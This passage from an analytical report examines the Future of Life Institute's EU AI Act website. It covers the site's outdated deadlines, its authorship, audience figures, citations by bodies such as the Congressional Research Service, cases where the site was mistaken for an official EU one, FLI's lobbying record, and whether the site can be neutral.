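### Sandboxes, tasks and standards

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) describes how each country is setting up its sandbox. On 1 September 2026 it still gave the deadline as 2 August 2026, although the Omnibus had postponed it to 2 August 2027. A reader could have concluded that every country without a sandbox was already breaking the law.

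FLI also publishes long tables of the tasks that the Act creates. The table for the Commission lists 39 pieces of secondary legislation, including nine sets of guidelines, and 34 categories of enforcement work. *The AI Act: Responsibilities of the EU Member States* lists 55 categories of enforcement work and 18 governance tasks. The tables are meant for civil society groups, academics and small businesses that lack the resources to monitor all this. They are still useful as a checklist of who has to do what, but the deadlines in an accompanying infographic, *EU AI Act Member States responsibilities infographic* (Mohrs and Zenner, 2024), are from before the Omnibus. Mohrs and Zenner also disclaim responsibility for the infographic's correctness.

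The page on technical standards covers why the EU wants them, how standards bodies write them and when they might be ready. Standards are voluntary, but a company that follows the official ones for high-risk systems is presumed to comply with the Act. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these in May 2023. They missed the August 2025 deadline, and the Commission describes the work as "still ongoing". The Commission's page is the better place to check on progress.

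### Who writes the guides

Some of the authors work for FLI and others are outside practitioners. Santeri Koivula, the FLI fellow who put together the whistleblowing guide, also takes corrections to the sandbox page. *Who Oversees AI in the EU* (2025), a study of national authorities, credits T. Emborg with the overview of implementation plans. FLI lists Taylor Jones as the author of the High-level summary and the AI Office overview, but Jones manages the website and may only have uploaded them.

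Kai Zenner, co-author of the infographic, worked for Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024). Øystein Endal and other compliance professionals wrote the guest post on modifying AI systems, drawing on their experience of running or advising businesses that use AI. FLI invites more guest posts on the site. The summary of the Code of Practice has no named author.

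## Who uses the website, and whether an advocacy group's guide can be neutral

In August 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) said the website had more than 150,000 users a month. In July, the institute claimed over 40,000 newsletter subscribers in the sign-up box on Uuk's page from 2021. Uuk's undated biography at Tech Policy Press lists over 45,000. All three figures are FLI's own.

FLI doesn't explain what it means by a "user". Web statistics usually count browsers or devices, so someone who opens the site at work and again on a phone may count twice. Visitors can also refuse the site's statistics cookies, and those who do may not count at all. The newsletter figure is easier to interpret. FLI's general newsletter has more than 70,000 subscribers, and the AI Act newsletter has over half as many, which is a lot for a bulletin about a single EU law.

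There are few outside measures of the audience. Reletter's *The EU AI Act Newsletter*, a profile for advertisers looking for newsletters, ranked the newsletter 110th in a Substack chart when issue 63 was recent, probably in late 2024. That position suggests a sizeable readership, though it doesn't give a subscriber count. No independent traffic figure for the website has come to light. Uuk's biography describes the site as "one of the top hits" in searches for the AI Act, which anyone can check, though search results vary by country and user.

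### Who links to it and cites it

The clearest example of a public body using the site is the US Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress. Its June 2025 report, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, cites the site three times, for the implementation timeline, the article on penalties and the chapter on support for innovation. The report cites the EU's official database for the full text of the Act and relies mostly on the Commission for the risk categories. The researchers seem to have used FLI's site as a convenient reference for details. Despite citing the site's timeline, the report gives August 2025 as the date when most transparency duties would apply, which is a year too early.

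The examples from universities are informal pages, not academic papers, that recommend the website to students, staff and other readers. A scholar's blog post, *Useful Resources from the Future of Life Institute (FLI)* (2024), suggests the AI Act Explorer to anyone who has to deal with the Act, which ran to 458 pages in the English version of April 2024. *EU AI Act*, a page in an online collection of notes on AI ethics, lists Parliament's website first as the official source and then FLI's as "very detailed". It also warns that much of FLI's money came from Vitalik Buterin.

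There is even less evidence from companies and the press. The law firm DDG recommended FLI's tools as an entry point, and the company Citadel AI supplied a Japanese translation of the Compliance Checker. *Awesome EU AI Act*, a public list of links, calls the site the "most comprehensive independent resource" and mentions 150,000 users, but that number almost certainly comes from FLI, so it isn't independent confirmation. The only example from the press is the technology site Dataconomy, which apparently mistook FLI's checker for the EU's.

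Some organisations send people to the official tools instead. For instance, Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, describes the Commission's Explorer and checker in its guidance to firms.

A link shows only that somebody thought a page was worth visiting. Evidence of reliance would be, for example, a compliance file showing that a company used the Checker to classify a recruitment tool, or an official's memo citing one of the guides as the reason for a decision. No such document is publicly known, but companies rarely publish their compliance files, so some may still rely on the site.

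### The "go-to resource" for policymakers

FLI calls its newsletter "the go-to resource for EU policymakers on the AI Act" but gives no survey or breakdown of subscribers by occupation to support this. Most of the 40,000 subscribers can't be EU policymakers, because far fewer people than that make EU policy on AI. The claim could still be true if the newsletter reached most of the people who make that policy.

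Kai Zenner, a parliamentary adviser, co-wrote an infographic for the site, and FLI uses his table in the Explorer. His involvement is the best hint that the website is known in the EU institutions, but because he is a contributor, it is weak evidence of what other officials read. No evidence has emerged that the website or the newsletter changed a policy decision. Any such influence would be hard to find, since the newsletter mostly summarises public announcements and articles that officials could have read elsewhere.

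### Reuse on other websites

FLI encourages other organisations to send their visitors to the Compliance Checker and provides images to help them do so. They can also embed the full tool in their own pages as an iframe, a window that displays one website inside another. FLI advises against this in most cases because iframes are awkward on phones and add cookies and scripts to visitors' devices. The tool has no API that would let developers build the questionnaire's logic into their own software.

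Sites that embed the Checker automatically get any corrections FLI makes, while copies of the guides stay as they were when they were made. But an embedded tool appears under the host's web address, which makes it less obvious that an advocacy group wrote the questions.

### Cases of mistaken identity

At least one university has presented the site as the EU's own. The University of Twente writes on *Interesting Links of the EU*, a page in its cyber safety section, that "the EU itself also provides useful pages". It then links to a site whose title includes "up-to-date developments and analyses". The AI ethics notes confirm that this is the title of FLI's site. Twente also recommends the Compliance Checker as a "nice first tool" for questions about AI systems in use or in development. An employee who followed this advice could easily mistake the result for the Commission's view.

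With Dataconomy, that makes two likely cases, which is too few to show how common the mistake is. Other sites have got it right. For example, the list *Awesome EU AI Act* names FLI as the owner and labels the Commission's checker "official".

The risk has probably grown since October 2025, when the Commission gave its own tools the same names as FLI's. A Latvian firm that followed its central bank's advice and searched for "AI Act Compliance Checker" might well end up on FLI's version, which in August 2026 still used the pre-Omnibus law. FLI did tell its own readers about the official tools, making the launch of the Commission's platform the lead item in issue 88 of The EU AI Act Newsletter.

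### What FLI has lobbied for

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was lobbying on the Act before it launched the website. Its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* is dated 4 August 2021, about two months before the website's probable launch. A reader's summary, *FutureOfLifeInstitute2021PositionPaperAIAct*, groups the paper's proposals under three aims: covering the full risks of AI, protecting fundamental rights and boosting innovation.

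FLI wanted developers to assess all of a system's intended uses, its foreseeable misuse, and harms to society that are negligible for each individual, such as the effect of micro-targeted advertising on an election. It wanted people affected by AI decisions to be able to take legal action, and whistleblowers to have a channel to the authorities. To support innovation, it proposed sandboxes open to companies across Europe. It also suggested letting a European AI board change the Act "on its own and without restrictions", which the summary's author thought went too far.

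FLI returned to several of these subjects in its *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (March 2022), but its main cause became general-purpose AI. The Commission's proposal focused on systems with a specific intended purpose. FLI argued that this would put the whole burden of meeting the high-risk requirements on companies, often small ones, that built products on somebody else's model and didn't know enough about that model to comply.

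The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (May 2022) offered draft articles to fix this. Developers of general-purpose systems would have to meet the Act's standards on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in full, and its other high-risk requirements "to the fullest extent possible". An outside body would have to assess each system before it went on the market. FLI published the paper on artificialintelligenceact.eu, with its own name and Uuk's email address on the cover.

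As the negotiations entered their last phase, Brakel and Uuk (2023) also proposed in *FLI Position Paper* that developers run "know your customer" checks, as banks do, to find out how other companies were using their systems and cut off access if necessary. They called for a new EU agency, the AI Office, as well. In *Protect the EU AI Act*, the Future of Life Institute opposed any exemption for foundation models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, and called voluntary codes "weak substitutes for mandatory regulation".

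FLI got part of what it wanted. The final Act has binding rules for general-purpose models, and there is an AI Office, though it is part of the Commission rather than a separate agency. The Act doesn't require customer checks or certification by an outside body for these models.

The Future of Life Institute still lobbies on the Act, and the newsletter's editor, Risto Uuk, takes part. He and Eliška Andrš wrote the institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), published on 19 November, about the procedure the Commission must follow when it enforces the Act against AI systems. The *Feedback* broadly supports the draft's rules on access to case files and on limitation periods, but asks for better protection of third parties who give the Commission information, and for equal treatment on time limits. Five days after it was published,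 Uuk sent out a newsletter issue on the AI Office's enforcement work.

### How much difference the lobbying made

Politico looked into FLI's influence in late 2022, in an article that the Armenian news site NEWS.am retold at length. According to this account, FLI had a team of three in Brussels and had influenced some of the most controversial parts of the Act, sometimes against the wishes of Google and Microsoft. Most people agreed that it had been effective. Zenner called its staff pragmatic and praised their legal and technical expertise, but found them "sometimes a bit too worried about technology". Others feared that FLI was drawing attention away from more pressing problems to unlikely threats. Some were also uneasy about its links to Elon Musk and to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to work out how to do the most good.

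One of FLI's causes at the time was a broader ban on manipulative AI. The Commission had proposed banning only "subliminal" techniques, and Brakel thought this would create loopholes. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two MEPs leading Parliament's work on the Act, was pushing for a broader ban. The final Article 5 also covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", as FLI had argued it should, but the account doesn't show that Tudorache took up the issue because of FLI.

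The same problem arises with general-purpose AI, which many others besides FLI wanted the Act to cover. *Byte by byte* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks corporate lobbying, describes a debate in Parliament that began in the summer of 2022 and intensified with the furore over ChatGPT. Critics of the focus on far-off AI risks also wanted these models covered. In the Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*, the foundation's president, Mark Surman, warned against "being distracted by hype" while supporting rules for general-purpose AI. FLI probably helped get the subject onto the agenda early, since its draft articles predate ChatGPT by half a year. It is impossible to tell whether the Act would have been different without FLI.

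The criticism of FLI's priorities has become a wider dispute about the people who enforce the Act. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, reported that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit have links to effective altruism, and contrasted the movement's focus on catastrophes with a tradition of AI ethics based on human rights. *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that superintelligence "should not be treated as an inevitable future" and that such narratives can crowd out democratic questions that have no technical answer. Neither objection is about the website, but both are relevant to which parts of the Act a guide by FLI is likely to emphasise.

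### Can the site be neutral?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) promises visitors "helpful, objective information" and is open about its interest in the law. It names itself in the footer and uses the "About us" page to invite questions about its recommendations on the Act. It says in the Checker's FAQ that it built the tool because it believes the Act supports its mission. On its main website, FLI describes the site as the work of its policy team and presents it directly above its position on how to improve the Act.

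Disclosure only helps people who notice it, though, and Twente evidently didn't. Even readers who notice it can't tell from it what FLI has left out, and an entirely accurate guide can still give a skewed picture of the law through its choice of subjects.

The site's menu in July 2026 reflected FLI's priorities. It had four pages on general-purpose AI, six on the AI Office, and others on whistleblowing and sandboxes, all subjects on which FLI had lobbied. In August, FLI also ran a banner about 40 new jobs at the AI Office, which fits its 2022 call for more public-sector capacity. The menu had no page on facial recognition, policing or migration, the subjects that human rights groups tend to worry about most.

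Timing is an innocent explanation for some of this, but not all of it. The rules for general-purpose models took effect more than two years before most high-risk rules will, so readers needed guides to them sooner. FLI also says it produced many of its resources in response to user feedback. But the Act's prohibitions, which cover some uses of facial recognition, took effect earlier still, and the menu had no guide to them.

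Within individual pages, there is less sign of bias. The Checker's FAQ addresses a politically important question, how many AI systems will count as high-risk. It gives the Commission's estimate of 5–15% along with two higher figures. One is appliedAI's finding of 18% among business systems, and the other comes from a survey of 113 European AI start-ups, 33% of which expected their own systems to be high-risk. The survey measured only expectations, but high figures help those who think the Act is too burdensome, so an organisation trying to persuade readers to support the law would have had good reason to leave them out.

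FLI's guide to enforcement is a harder test of neutrality because the subject is closer to FLI's lobbying. FLI favours the reading that would extend the law's reach on both of the guide's unsettled points, which are complaints by ordinary people and models sold only outside the EU. It asked for a right of complaint in 2022, so it is not disinterested. But it is open about the uncertainty, and the guide alone gives a lawyer enough information to disagree with its reading.

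The newsletter is easier to criticize, at least in Uuk's issue of 24 November 2026. The three items under "Developments" are neutral summaries of Commission announcements, with links. Under "Analyses", Uuk gives a full paragraph to the open letter on enforcement, in which The Future Society and two other groups call for measures up to fines and removal from the market. He attributes the arguments to them ("They argue") but includes no reply from a company or from anyone who thinks the rules are too strict. The item also doesn't mention that one of the letter's backers, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, once worked with Uuk on a project for the World Economic Forum.
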